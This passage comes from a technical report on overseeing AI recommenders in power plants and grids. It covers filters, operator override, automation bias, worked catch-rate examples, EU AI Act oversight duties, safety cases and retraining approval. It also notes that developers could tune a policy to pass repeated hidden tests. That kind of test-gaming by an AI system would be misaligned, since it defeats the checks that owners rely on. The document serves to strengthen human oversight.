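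Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) go further in *Assured Autonomy*, arguing that filtering a model's output afterwards is a brittle way to impose limits. They want developers to build the limits into the model and test it against worst-case conditions. Their main concern is generative AI, which can produce almost anything. The objection has less force for a boiler policy, which outputs a short list of numbers that a filter can check one by one. It applies more strongly to delayed effects, because the filter may not predict far enough ahead.

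The number of interventions is a useful measure of how much the plant relies on the filter. In Malik's outage test, the shield blocked about 15% of the flat policy's actions. If a boiler's filter blocked actions at that rate, the owner should withdraw the policy and find out why, even if the filter had caught every dangerous action so far.

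## Whether operators can spot and override a wrong recommendation

A filter can block a recommendation that breaks a written limit, but wasteful or subtly dangerous advice can still get through. In advisory mode, the operator is the next check. Operators *override* a recommended or automatic action when they reject or reverse it. In advisory mode, they can do this by leaving the setting alone. In closed-loop mode, they have to notice an action that has already begun and then undo it, which is harder.

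Some owners don't know which of these modes they are using. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) reports a survey by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation. Among operational AI deployments in industrial plants, 26% could write data or commands to the control system. Respondents were unsure whether another 26% could, so they could not tell whether withholding approval would stop an action.

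### What a working override needs

To spot and override a wrong recommendation, an operator needs time, independent information, skill, authority and a fallback. If any one of these is missing, the override can be useless, and each such failure tends to leave evidence in the plant's records.

| Need | How it fails | Possible sign in the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The next recommendation or an alarm arrives before the operator finishes checking | Approvals within seconds, or several at once |
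| Independent information | The operator checks the advice against the same reading that misled the policy | No other screen opened before approval; missed errors that share one faulty sensor |
| Skill | The operator no longer knows what a good setting looks like | Slower recoveries when the recommender is off |
| Authority | Operators expect blame for lost savings | Overrides drop after managers set a target for acceptance |
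| Fallback | Rejecting the advice leaves the operator with nothing better to do | Rejections followed minutes later by acceptance of the same advice |

A system such as DeepThermal recommends 30 to 50 settings, which would take an operator five to eight minutes to check at ten seconds each. An operator who also has alarms to answer will probably check a few familiar settings and trust the rest.

Checking a recommendation against the same faulty sensor the policy used can be worse than not checking, because it makes the operator more confident in the wrong recommendation. If an oxygen sensor reads higher than the true level and the policy therefore recommends cutting the air, a separate carbon monoxide measurement would give the operator a reason to refuse.

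An operator's authority to override a recommendation depends partly on the display. DeepThermal marks large disagreements in red, so a justified override looks like a mistake to a supervisor who walks past while it is in effect. A neutral colour for "operator disagrees", with a space for the reason, would record the same information without implying fault.

Plants already collect much of the data needed to find these failures. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) notes that control systems store manual interventions in audit trails and databases, but companies rarely analyse them. The researchers extracted measures such as the time to the first manual action, the number of screens and procedures opened, and the number of alarms acknowledged. They treat acknowledging many alarms, or opening many procedures, as a possible sign that an operator has lost sight of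 the critical problem.

None of these signs is conclusive. An expert may approve good advice in three seconds because the situation is familiar, and an operator who opens six screens may be checking carefully or may be confused. The measures also lose their value if managers use them to rate staff, because operators can easily open an extra screen before clicking "accept". They are more useful for choosing which cases to discuss with the crew.

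### Why people follow bad advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated aid even when other evidence contradicts it. It can lead an operator to carry out a wrong recommendation, or to miss a problem because the aid didn't report it. The second error is easy to overlook in an advisory system. If every value on the screen matches the policy's choice, the operator may assume the boiler is healthy, although the policy only compares settings and doesn't check for a leaking tube.

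People also rely on automation too little. In 1997 the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called this *disuse*, and called relying on automation too much *misuse*. If one shift accepts every recommendation and another ignores them all, a plant has both problems, but its average acceptance rate looks moderate.

Lisanne Bainbridge's classic 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" warned about the demands automation places on operators, with power grids among its opening examples. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) applies that warning to control rooms. Automation leaves people with the newest and most difficult situations, so they need more skill than before and a lighter workload. When a recommender handles routine adjustments, operators get less practice but must still use their own judgement when it fails.

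Marot and Rozier's team at RTE reports that grid operators now explore possible actions by hand, largely from experience, and test their choice in a simulation tool. The team lists *anchoring*, or relying too heavily on the first piece of information, among the biases that can harm these decisions. If a recommender's proposal appears before operators have explored actions themselves, they may simulate only that proposal, even though the tool would let them compare several.

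Experience helps operators spot a wrong recommendation, but it can also lead them to miss one. According to Marot and colleagues, new operators reason slowly and can miss new information while they concentrate, whereas experts decide quickly by intuition and may overlook an unusual detail. An expert could therefore miss a wrong recommendation more easily if it resembles a common good one than if it looks strange.

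An inexpensive precaution is to withhold the recommendation, in a small sample of cases, until the operator has entered a choice. Comparing the two choices shows whether the operator still forms an independent opinion. This takes time, so it suits planned switching or slow boiler adjustments better than an emergency.

### A year of recommendations

Readers can learn little about oversight from the usual records, as an invented example shows. A recommender makes one recommendation every half hour, or 17,520 a year, and 1 in 1,000 is wrong. The operators catch 60% of the wrong recommendations and reject 5% of the correct ones.

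There are then about 17.5 wrong recommendations a year. The operators catch 10.5 and follow 7. They also reject about 875 good ones, so the share of overrides that are correct catches is

10.5 / (10.5 + 875) ≈ 1.2%, or about 1 in 84.

The operators' overrides prevented more than half of the errors. But operators who look back on a year of overrides would conclude that they were nearly always wrong to object, and a manager might ask them to object less.

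The table compares these operators with three others who see the same recommendations.

| Operators | Wrong ones caught | Wrong ones followed | Good ones rejected | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, as above | 10.5 | 7.0 | 875 | 94.9% |
| Reject 1 in 20 at random | 0.9 | 16.6 | 875 | 95.0% |
| Warier: catch 80%, reject 15% of good ones | 14.0 | 3.5 | 2,625 | 84.9% |
| Accept everything | 0 | 17.5 | 0 | 100% |

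The careful operators catch about twelve times as many errors as those who reject at random, but the two groups have almost the same acceptance rate, so an owner can't use that rate to tell them apart. A high rate may mean that the policy is good, that operators have stopped checking, or both, while a low rate may mean that they are checking carefully or that they dislike the recommender.

A better measure separates the ability to recognise errors from the willingness to object. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, calculates this ability as

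d′ = z(share of wrong ones caught) − z(share of good ones rejected),

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. The careful operators have a d′ of 0.25 + 1.64 ≈ 1.9. The warier ones have almost the same value, 0.84 + 1.04 ≈ 1.9, so they are no better at recognising errors. They simply object more often. Operators who reject at random have a d′ of zero.

Warier operators prevent 3.5 more errors a year but reject 1,750 more good recommendations, or 500 for each error prevented. The extra wariness is worthwhile if following a wrong recommendation costs more than 500 times what following a good one earns. That is unlikely if the error only wastes a little coal for half an hour, but quite possible if it trips the boiler.

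At two minutes per recommendation, the operators spend 584 hours a year checking, or about 56 hours for each error they catch. An owner might get better results by requesting fewer recommendations and having operators spend more time on each.

#### Where the example is too optimistic

The example treats errors as independent, but a drifting sensor or a new type of coal could make most of a day's 48 recommendations wrong. If operators rely on the same sensor, they may miss all of these errors. The catch rate could still average 60% over several years, even if operators caught nearly every error in some weeks and none in the week when errors were most dangerous.

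Operators also get very little practice at catching errors. If five crews share the work, each receives about 3.5 wrong recommendations a year. If the policy improves and only 1 in 10,000 recommendations is wrong, each crew receives a wrong one about every three years. The plant then has fewer errors, but the crews may no longer catch 60% of them.

Operators also get poor feedback on their decisions. When they reject a good recommendation, they never learn what it would have gained. If they follow a slightly wrong one, efficiency falls a little, and they may attribute the drop to the coal. Marot and colleagues also warn about *outcome bias*, which is judging a decision by its result instead of the reasoning behind it. An operator who rejects advice for a sound reason and then gets a bad result by chance may wrongly conclude that rejecting it was a mistake.

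Finally, the owner doesn't know the catch rate, because nobody records the errors that operators miss. The owner can estimate it in a training simulator by mixing known errors into ordinary recommendations. If operators catch 30 of 50, the estimate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46% to 74%. They would probably catch a smaller share at work, because seeing an error in every ten recommendations keeps them alert in the simulator. Testing them on 50 errors at the real rate of 1 in 1,000 would require 50,000 recommendations, which would take almost three years at one every half hour.

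### What experiments with operators have measured

Recent experiments in simulated control rooms have mostly tested whether support helps people deal with a plant fault. Amazu and colleagues recruited 92 people with an average age of 25, mainly master's students in chemical engineering, for a study using a simulated formaldehyde plant, and analysed results from 87 of them. One group had ordinary alarms and paper procedures. A second had prioritised alarms, a third had prioritised alarms and on-screen procedures, and a fourth had the same support as the third plus AI decision support.

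Each participant faced three faults. In one, an automatic pressure control failed, and the participant had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand. In another, the main nitrogen supply failed and the backup started slowly. The hardest involved a temperature control failure and a flood of alarms, and the participant had to spend 18 minutes keeping the reactor from overheating or shutting down.

Prioritising the alarms made little difference to the two easier tasks, but the group with prioritised alarms made fewer errors during the alarm flood (p = 0.034). The team made 31 statistical comparisons between the groups with and without prioritised alarms, and about one or two would be expected to fall below 0.05 by chance even if prioritising had no effect. Seven did, so prioritising probably had some effect, but the evidence that it reduced errors is weak. Moving the procedures from paper to the screen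 shortened response times in the pressure task (p = 0.029), but didn't significantly change the error rate or the consequences in any of the reported results.

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, tested reinforcement learning with 47 participants in the same kind of simulated plant. A model built from expert knowledge detected the abnormality, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning then suggested specific control settings. The researchers compared participants with and without this support, using eye trackers, smartwatches, questionnaires and simulator logs. They report that the support reduced participants' perceived workload and improved their *situational awareness*, which is their understanding of what is happening and what is likely to happen next.

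Abbas and colleagues also summarise an earlier experiment with 32 graduate students, who had to find the right procedure for an abnormal event in a nuclear plant. A decision-support system reduced both their errors and their decision time by 25%.

These results are reasonable evidence that good advice can help inexperienced people under pressure. They don't provide a catch rate for the worked example, because comparing people with and without help during a fault measures how useful the help is. Measuring how often operators notice bad advice requires giving them bad advice. Students may also behave differently from operators with fifteen years at one plant, who know its quirks but may be more set in their habits. The two formaldehyde studies are not fully independent, because they share a simulator and several researchers.

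Abbas and colleagues suggest extending their system so that it intervenes when it detects high workload or predicts that the operator is likely to fail. It could take over control and ask for approval to automate the recovery. This could help an overwhelmed trainee, but it is risky when the operator is right and the policy is wrong. An operator who departs from the recommended procedure and opens many screens might be confused, or might have found a fault that the policy can't detect. Amazu and colleagues cite earlier work that classified operators' workload from control-room data with 61% accuracy for crews and about 72% for individuals. A system with that accuracy shouldn't be able to take authority away from the operator.

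#### Grid and rail control rooms

Researchers working with professional grid operators have made more progress in deploying AI tools than in measuring their results. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions, one of the first AI-based decision-support tools in a transmission operator's control room. The paper comes from AI4REALNET, a European research project that develops AI assistance for power grids, railways and air traffic. GridOptions uses an optimisation method that looks for varied solutions to produce several plans for relieving congested lines, and operators keep full control over which one to carry out.

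The framework for designing such assistance recommends making the AI's output understandable. It also suggests that the AI could show operators patterns in their own decisions to make them aware of their biases. These ideas are sensible, but a deployed tool and a design framework can't establish how many poor plans an operator would reject.

Railways are at an earlier stage. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe dispatchers who reschedule trains using traffic-management software, while researchers test reinforcement learning in simulators such as Flatland. A trial with dispatchers could adapt the method described above, using past disruptions and including some plans that experts know to be bad. It should record whether dispatchers reject those plans, how long they take and what they do instead.

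### Aids that might help operators catch errors

#### Explanations

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies for Power Grid Operations* (2025), Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini call explanation an open challenge. They argue that operators won't accept decisions they can't understand, and propose *counterfactual explanations*, which describe how a change in the input would change the output. For example, the screen might show that the policy would have left the air valve alone if the oxygen reading had been 3.5% instead of 4%.

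Such an explanation can be very useful to an operator who already distrusts the oxygen sensor, because it shows that the recommendation depends on that sensor. It also gives the operator one specific fact to check instead of 50 settings. But it explains only why the policy made the recommendation, and doesn't show whether the sensor readings match conditions in the boiler. If the sensor is wrong and the operator doesn't know, the explanation will be misleading even though it is accurate and sounds sensible.

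A good explanation may also make operators more willing to accept bad advice. Marot and colleagues worry that persuasive recommendations could lead staff to rely too heavily on a system. Owners should therefore test explanations on wrong recommendations as well as right ones. If operators accept more of both, the explanation has increased trust without improving oversight. Methods for generating counterfactual explanations in reinforcement learning also still need work. Marzari and colleagues cite a survey that found the existing ones limited.

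#### Confidence displays

A confidence display could help operators decide which recommendations to check. Suppose that in the worked example, a display marks 10% of recommendations as uncertain, including 70% of the wrong ones. Operators check only the marked recommendations and, with more time for each, catch 80% of the errors among them.

With the display, operators review 1,752 recommendations a year instead of 17,520, and reject about 87 good ones instead of 875. They catch 9.8 wrong recommendations, slightly fewer than before, and follow 7.7, including 5.3 that the display presented as reliable. The display has saved a great deal of work and preserved nearly all the good advice, but it hasn't made the plant safer.

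The result would be worse if the policy were highly confident in unfamiliar conditions, which can happen when its models share the same mistake. Operators could still check a random sample of the unmarked recommendations. They would catch few errors this way, but the owner could learn that the display leaves errors unmarked.

#### Several options

GridOptions uses *evaluative AI*, which gives evidence for and against several options instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. Leyli-abadi and colleagues say that this uses human expertise and reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance. This is plausible, because an operator who has to choose between three plans can't just accept a single recommendation, and the evidence against a plan might include the detail that makes it unsuitable that day.

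A list of three plans gives the operator more to read than a single recommendation, and the operator may choose whichever plan is at the top. The plans can also share an error. If the software's data show a line as in service when it is out for repair, all three plans may depend on that line. Randomising the order of the plans in training sessions would show whether operators favour the first one. The list should always include doing nothing and leave room for the operator's own plan.

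#### Early alarms

Leyli-abadi and colleagues also describe an earlier design in which a grid agent alerts the operator in advance when it has little confidence in its actions, so that control doesn't pass suddenly to someone who hasn't been following events. How early the alarm must come depends on the remedy. Marot and colleagues note that operators can switch a line quickly, but starting a power station can take hours. An alarm ten minutes before an overload would leave time to switch a line, but not to start a generator that needs two hours.

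Earlier warnings are usually less certain, so they produce more false alarms. If an alarm sounds without cause in 1% of half-hour periods, operators will get roughly 175 false alarms a year, or ten for every wrong recommendation in the worked example. Amazu and colleagues' results during the alarm flood suggest that it may be better to give the new alarm a clear priority among the existing ones than to simply add another audible alarm. The alarm doesn't help when the policy is confident and wrong, so it can't replace the operator's own checks.

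### Losing the skill to take over

Marot and colleagues consider over-reliance and loss of skill among the most damaging effects an assistant could have in a control room. Operators know their part of the grid in detail, and learning a different part can take months of training. If a recommender makes the routine decisions for several years, experienced staff may lose that knowledge and new staff may never acquire it. Marot and colleagues recommend regular training and manual problem-solving.

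Another SANS survey suggests that people at many plants already have doubts about manual operation. Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (November 2026) reports that only 15% of 696 respondents said their critical processes could sustain safe production in manual mode for more than 48 hours. Another 34% said they were partially capable, 40% didn't know, and the remaining 11% presumably said they were not capable.

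The question concerned cyberattacks, specifically manual operation without the central control system (the DCS or, at widely spread sites, SCADA). This is much harder than running a boiler without a recommender, because operators would also lose the conventional controllers' central screens and commands. So a plant in the other 85% might still be able to switch off a recommender without difficulty. The figure matters most to an owner whose fallback is manual operation, or whose recommender could fail in the same cyberattack as the control system.

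The survey doesn't measure skill loss either. It asked for opinions at a single point in time, and a plant may lack the staff or equipment to run manually even if its operators are skilled. Reports differ about who answered. Help Net Security describes the respondents as the people who would run the manual controls, while Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* calls them IT and security professionals. A security specialist could easily be unsure about something the shift supervisor knows. The true share of capable plants might be well above 15%, or below it if respondents overestimated themselves.

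The large number of "don't know" answers is the most useful result, because a plant can find out by trying. In a 2023 SANS Institute survey, 56% of organisations had a documented and exercised plan for running in a reduced or manual capacity during a cyber incident. That question differed from the one behind the 15% figure, so the two results don't show a decline. A plan may also cover only a few hours. In the 2026 survey, security leaders said that plant managers and frontline engineers and operators had to attend only 58% of their discussion-based exercises, although these people would keep the process going.

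Practice without the recommender needn't be expensive. If a boiler runs without it for one full day a month, with three shifts a day and five crews, each crew gets about seven practice shifts a year. The plant loses the recommender's benefit on 12 days a year, which is about 130 tons of coal if DeepThermal's developers are right that it saves 4,000 tons a year. The owner can also regularly compare the plant's efficiency with and without the recommender. If efficiency on the days without it gets worse each year while the equipment stays the same, the crews may be losing skill.

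Practice days should include some difficult conditions. Running a steady boiler in mild weather for a day gives crews little practice at recovering from a mill failure, so they also need to rehearse faults in a simulator. Working without the central control system requires different skills and often more people, so crews should practise it separately. SANS advises plants to test their plans at least once a year with the operators who would run the equipment by hand.

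### The human-oversight duty in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes some of these needs legal duties for high-risk systems. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively during use, with measures that suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The provider may build some measures into the product and specify others for the organisation using it to carry out.

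As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system in a way that leaves it in a safe state.

The article mentions automation bias particularly for systems that give information or recommendations to a human decision-maker. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

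These duties cover skill, authority and, through the requirement for a safe stop, part of the need for a fallback. They cover time and independent information less fully. An operator might have an override button, a training certificate and full authority to refuse, yet have only five seconds to decide and see only the reading that caused the policy's error. It would be hard to call that effective oversight, but the article sets no minimum time for decisions and no minimum share of errors that operators must catch. Being aware of automation bias doesn't remove it either. Results from simulator sessions with deliberate errors would be much better evidence than training attendance records.

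Stopping the AI has to leave both the software and the equipment in a safe state, so the operator of an overloaded grid needs a procedure for relieving the overload as well as a stop button.

The owner of an advisory recommender can use the list to find gaps even if the system isn't legally classed as high-risk, because a boiler operator faces the same difficulties either way.

### Safeguard or scapegoat

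Official advice on AI in critical infrastructure generally favours keeping a person in the loop. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024), a report from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, calls human oversight crucial, along with rigorous testing and validation. Operators can notice smoke, an odd noise or a maintenance crew that doesn't appear in the data, and they can telephone a colleague. They can also refuse an instruction that satisfies every written limit but makes no sense, which a filter that only checks those limits can't do.

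The opposing view is that a human in the loop mainly shifts blame to the operator. The supplier can say that its software only gave advice, and the owner can say that a qualified person approved it. The log contains the operator's name beside the decision. In the worked example, careful operators approve seven wrong recommendations a year. If one of these causes an accident, an investigator can examine it alone and ask why the operator missed an error that seems obvious afterwards. The investigator can easily forget that there were 17,519 other recommendations to review that year.

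The careful operators cut the errors that reach the plant from 17.5 a year to 7, which is a worthwhile reduction. But they still miss 40% of errors, whereas a safety function at SIL 1, the lowest integrity level, may fail no more than 10% of the time when needed. An owner therefore can't substitute operator approval for a protection system. Approval is an adequate safeguard when an error would do little harm and can be reversed, or when other equipment would stop serious harm, but not when it is the only barrier to an explosion or a blackout.

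Marot and colleagues hold that operators are ultimately responsible for managing a critical system, and that an assistant must make clear who is in charge. That is reasonable for decisions that operators can control. It would be unfair to hold an operator responsible for accepting a wrong recommendation that appeared for five seconds, depended on a faulty sensor and came with a high confidence score. The developer is better placed to prevent errors in the policy, and the owner decides how many recommendations each operator must check, how the plant trains its staff and whether managers discourage overrides.

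An owner can reduce the unfairness by agreeing on these responsibilities before the recommender goes into use. The agreement should state what operators have to check, how much time they get, and that nobody will penalise them for overriding a recommendation in good faith, even if it costs the plant money. It should also require the software to record what the operator could see when approving a recommendation, including alarms and other pending recommendations. Investigators can then judge whether the operator had a real chance to catch the error.

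## Approving the system and keeping the approval valid

Before a recommender goes into regular use, someone has to decide whether the tests, filters and operator checks are good enough together. In high-hazard industries, engineers often set out the reasons for such a decision in a safety case. A safety case covers one use in one setting, so a change to the plant, the fuel or the policy can make it out of date.

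### How a safety case is built

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "operators can follow this advice on air valves without making an explosion more likely". The claim applies only under stated operating conditions, such as certain loads and types of coal. The argument then divides the claim into smaller ones until evidence such as a test result, a wiring diagram or a maintenance record can support each one directly. Engineers often draw the argument as a tree, using a standard set of symbols called Goal Structuring Notation.

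A good safety case also lists the doubts that would defeat it. Some, if confirmed, would show that a claim is false, as when a dangerous recommendation gets past the filter. Others would remove the reason for believing a claim that may still be true. Suppose a trial found that low-oxygen alarms were no more frequent on days with the recommender than on days without it, but a technician had disabled one of the alarms. The advice may still be safe, but the alarm count no longer supports that conclusion. For each doubt, the owner can gather more evidence, exclude the affected conditions, or accept the remaining risk and record who accepted it.

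### AMLAS and its extension to reinforcement learning

The best-known method for machine-learning components is AMLAS, from the University of York. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

1. Scoping: decide which of the whole system's safety requirements the component has to meet.
2. Requirements: translate them into properties that engineers can measure in a model.
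3. Data: specify, collect and check the data.
4. Learning: train the model and test it internally.
5. Verification: test the model on data that the developers didn't use.
6. Deployment: connect the model to the real system, test the combination, and keep checking the assumptions during use.

Each stage of the method ends with a written part of the argument. The method produces 34 items of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for the pedestrian-detection part of an emergency braking system.

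AMLAS is mainly for supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it for policies. The main change is to the data stage, which produces plans for training, internal testing and verification instead of fixed datasets. A separate team writes the verification plan, which the developers can't see while they work. This makes it harder to tune a policy to pass its final test.

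Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated delivery vehicle that had to reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, collide in no more than 10%, and spend no more than 20 time steps of any mission in unsafe zones. The developers' 1,000 internal trials gave a success rate of 60.2%, and the verification team's 500 random trials gave 60.8%. The verifiers then ran 250 trials that started close to the obstacle. The success rate fell to 57.6%, and the average time in unsafe zones rose from 15.5 steps to 23.5. Imrie and colleagues concluded that the vehicle had failed and that the team should return to the data stage.

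The targeted trials are the best argument for a separate verification team, because the vehicle had seemed acceptable in the random ones. But the example also shows that a careful process can accept weak evidence. With 1,000 trials, a measured rate of 60.2% is consistent with a true rate of about 57% to 63%, so it doesn't establish that the vehicle meets the 60% requirement. The team also checked the limit of 20 steps per mission against an average of 15.5, which could include many missions above 20.

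The verifiers also used model checking, which calculates the probability of an outcome from a simplified mathematical model. The codes for "collided" and "reached the goal" are swapped in the published formulas, which, read literally, require the vehicle to crash at least 60% of the time. This is probably a slip in the paper, since the reported results fit the intended meaning, but it shows why AMLAS calls for a justification that a formal property means the same as the safety requirement behind it.

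### Standards for learned controllers

ISO and IEC are preparing a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to succeed TR 5469, the report whose usage levels and technology classes an earlier section described. BSI, the British standards body, says its scope includes AI within a safety function and conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI. A boiler recommender with ordinary flame protection behind it is close to the second case. The part with worked examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026. An owner can use the drafts for planning but shouldn't accept a supplier's claim of certification to them.

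Researchers have used TR 5469 to design advisory systems. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes a tool for ships that refuel with compressed hydrogen. If hydrogen leaks, the tool estimates the leakage rate and forecasts how the gas will spread, so that operators can act before it reaches a flammable concentration. A conventional emergency shutdown system works independently of the forecast. Software checks the incoming data and monitors the models, and operators can override the output.

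Flehmig and colleagues place the tool at Level D, where the AI has no effect on the safety function. This classification is easier to defend for a forecast than for advice on boiler valves, but it is still open to doubt because an operator who trusts a reassuring forecast may wait instead of stopping the leak. The shutdown system would then have to act more often. The forecast and the shutdown system also use the same sensor inputs in this design, so one faulty reading could cause errors in both. The team tested the models on an open dataset of hydrogen releases in a rectangular channel, but not yet on data from a ship.

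### A safety case for a boiler recommender

The following invented case covers a recommender that advises on air valves at one coal-fired unit.

Claim: operators can use the advice without raising the risk of death, serious injury or major equipment damage above its present level.

The operating conditions for approval are loads of 200 to 300 megawatts, types of coal on an approved list, all mills and fans in service, one named version of the policy, and no more than five valve changes every ten minutes.

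| Supporting claim | Evidence | Doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Flame protection works whatever the recommender does | Network drawings, regular tests, separate sensors | The two systems share a sensor nobody noticed |
| A filter keeps every recommendation within the written limits | It blocked every bad recommendation that engineers fed it | An engineer copied a limit wrongly or left one out |
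| Following the advice brings the boiler no closer to danger | An 88-day alternating trial found no increase in low-oxygen alarms or trips | The trial included no wet coal |
| Operators have a real chance to reject bad advice | Crews caught 30 of 50 planted errors in a simulator | Crews approve advice within seconds at work |
| Crews can run the boiler without the recommender | Monthly practice days | Recovery from faults is getting slower |
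| The owner will notice when the operating conditions no longer hold | Coal analyses, drift charts and a named engineer | The coal analysis arrives after the coal has burned |

The owner can easily deal with the doubt about wet coal by taking wet coal off the approved list until a trial has covered it. A late coal analysis is harder to deal with, because the owner would have to test each delivery before use or switch the recommender off until the result arrives.

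#### Moving the same recommender to closed-loop mode

If the policy sets the valves directly, nobody approves its actions, so the claim about operators becomes false. Suppose one dangerous recommendation gets past the filter every two years. If operators catch 60% of these recommendations, they follow one every five years. If the protection system fails once in 200 demands, an accident happens about once in 1,000 years with the operators and about once in 400 years without them. The real increase could be greater, since a closed-loop policy usually acts more often.

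The trial no longer supports the claim that the advice is harmless, because operators may have rejected the worst recommendations or carried out only part of each set. The owner needs a new trial in which the policy acts within a narrow range.

Practice days also become poor evidence that the fallback works, because a crew that starts a shift without the recommender has time to prepare, while a closed-loop policy can fail at any moment. The case therefore needs results from the fallback tests described earlier.

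The claim about flame protection may still be true, but the recommender now needs a connection that can send commands to the control system. The old network drawings don't cover this connection, so engineers have to check that nobody can reach the protection equipment through it. The filter works as before, but the safety argument depends on it much more, so the filter may now need an integrity level.

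### Changes that invalidate an approval

An approval should list the changes that suspend it. The last column of the table gives the least that an owner should repeat.

| Change | Why the old evidence may not apply | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New type of coal | It burns differently at the same settings | Tests on records of similar coal, then shadow mode while burning the new coal |
| Worn or repaired equipment | A valve position no longer gives the same airflow | Checks on the predicted effect of each affected control |
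| Moved or recalibrated sensor | The same reading has a different meaning | Limit and sensor-fault tests that involve it |
| Retraining on new records | Advice may change in conditions that nobody has checked | All simulation, fault and filter tests, then shadow mode |
| New reward, limits or network design | The policy may have different priorities | The same tests, a review of the reward and a new live trial |
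| New plant | The equipment, sensors and operators are different | The whole safety case, except tests of shared software |

Zhan and colleagues use the same algorithm and back-end software at every DeepThermal plant, so tests of that code can carry over from one plant to another, although tests of a trained policy can't.

Wear is the hardest change to handle because it is gradual, so there is no obvious date on which the approval should lapse. The owner can choose a measurable threshold in advance, such as when a five-point valve movement changes the airflow by 25% less than it did during the tests. An expiry date, such as one year after approval, would cover changes that nobody thought to measure.

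*ARC-2*, a company's draft paper on certifying robots (Eide and Holt, 2026), usefully distinguishes changes in a system from changes in its surroundings. It proposes reducing the system's authority if its behaviour gets worse. If the surroundings drift away from those in the certification tests, it proposes certifying the system again or revising the approved conditions, without reducing the system's authority. For a boiler, it would be safer to reduce the system's authority in the second case too. When the plant begins to burn unfamiliar coal, the owner has no evidence that the advice is still safe, and operators can run the boiler without it during the review.

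### Whether each retrained policy needs approval

DeepThermal's developers can retrain its policy every few months, but their paper doesn't discuss approving the new versions. Hawkins and colleagues, writing about machine learning in general, state that the deployment process applies to every update as well as to the first installation.

Each new policy therefore needs its own approval, but the owner doesn't have to write a new safety case every time. The first case can define a routine update as one that uses new training records but keeps the same inputs, reward, limits and network design. Eide and Holt propose a similar arrangement and compare it to the change plans that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts for medical devices. For high-risk systems that continue to learn in use, the EU's AI Act also exempts changes from a new conformity assessment if the provider specified them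 at the first one.

For a routine update, the owner could use this procedure:

1. Confirm that only the training records have changed.
2. Repeat every simulation, fault, sensor and filter test, and include each failure found since the last approval.
3. Run the old and new policies on the same 10,000 recorded states. Engineers should explain the largest differences, even if the average difference is small.
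4. Run the new policy in shadow mode for at least two weeks, and for longer if the load hardly varies.
5. Have a named engineer at the plant sign the approval, and keep the old version ready to reinstall.

The third step can reveal changes that would not show up in an average. A new policy might be within one point of the old one in 9,900 states and differ by 20 points in the other 100. If all 100 come from low-load operation, the new policy behaves differently in the conditions that operators see least often.

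A full live trial of each version usually isn't feasible. If a policy is retrained every three months, the 88-day trial described earlier would finish just as that policy was due for replacement. The owner could retrain once a year and run a full trial each time, or treat an earlier trial as evidence for the training method and rely on shorter tests for each version. Annual retraining gives better evidence about the policy in use, provided the boiler doesn't change much during the year.

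Retraining when monitoring shows a need makes more sense than retraining on a fixed schedule, which creates work even when nothing has changed. But a policy trained for new equipment can give worse advice as that equipment wears, so refusing to retrain isn't automatically safer.

Repeated approvals gradually weaken the tests too. If developers see the results of the same hidden tests every quarter, they will learn what the tests contain. The verification team should add new scenarios each time and keep some of the results private.

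### When the records show the policy's own choices

Before a plant installs a recommender, different shifts run the boiler in different ways, and the records show the results of each. Once operators follow the advice, the records mostly show the results of the actions the policy recommended. This leaves much less evidence about the alternatives for training the next policy.

A condition might appear in 1,000 of every million records. If operators used to choose something other than the policy's preferred setting half the time, the old records contain 500 examples of alternatives. If they now follow the advice 95% of the time, the new records contain 50. Because the records are less than a minute apart, those 50 could come from only two or three occasions. DeepThermal trains on one to two years of data, so after two years of use its training set could contain no data from before the recommender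 was introduced.

Retraining on the new data can lower the policy's estimate of a setting it overestimates, because operators try that setting and get disappointing results. If the policy underestimates a better setting, operators rarely try it, so the mistake never shows up in the records and persists.

Overrides add some variety to the data, but they can mislead a model in the same way as the wet-coal records described earlier. If operators reject advice mainly when an unmeasured problem is lowering efficiency, the model may attribute the low efficiency to their settings and rate the rejected advice even more highly, although they were right to reject it.

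The problem can also undermine a safeguard in offline training, which is to keep a policy close to the recorded behaviour. At first, the records show how experienced operators ran the system, but after a few retrainings they show what the previous policy did. If each version can move a valve three points beyond the range in its records, eight versions can move it 24 points beyond the operators' original range, though no single update would look large. Engineers should compare each version with the original operators' settings as well as with the version before it.

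Each record should state which policy version was running, what it recommended and what the operator did. Engineers can also keep a sample of records from before the recommender was introduced, although wear makes these less relevant over time. The monthly practice days add about 35,000 records a year of operators' own choices, or 3% of the total, but these cover only twelve days of weather and coal.

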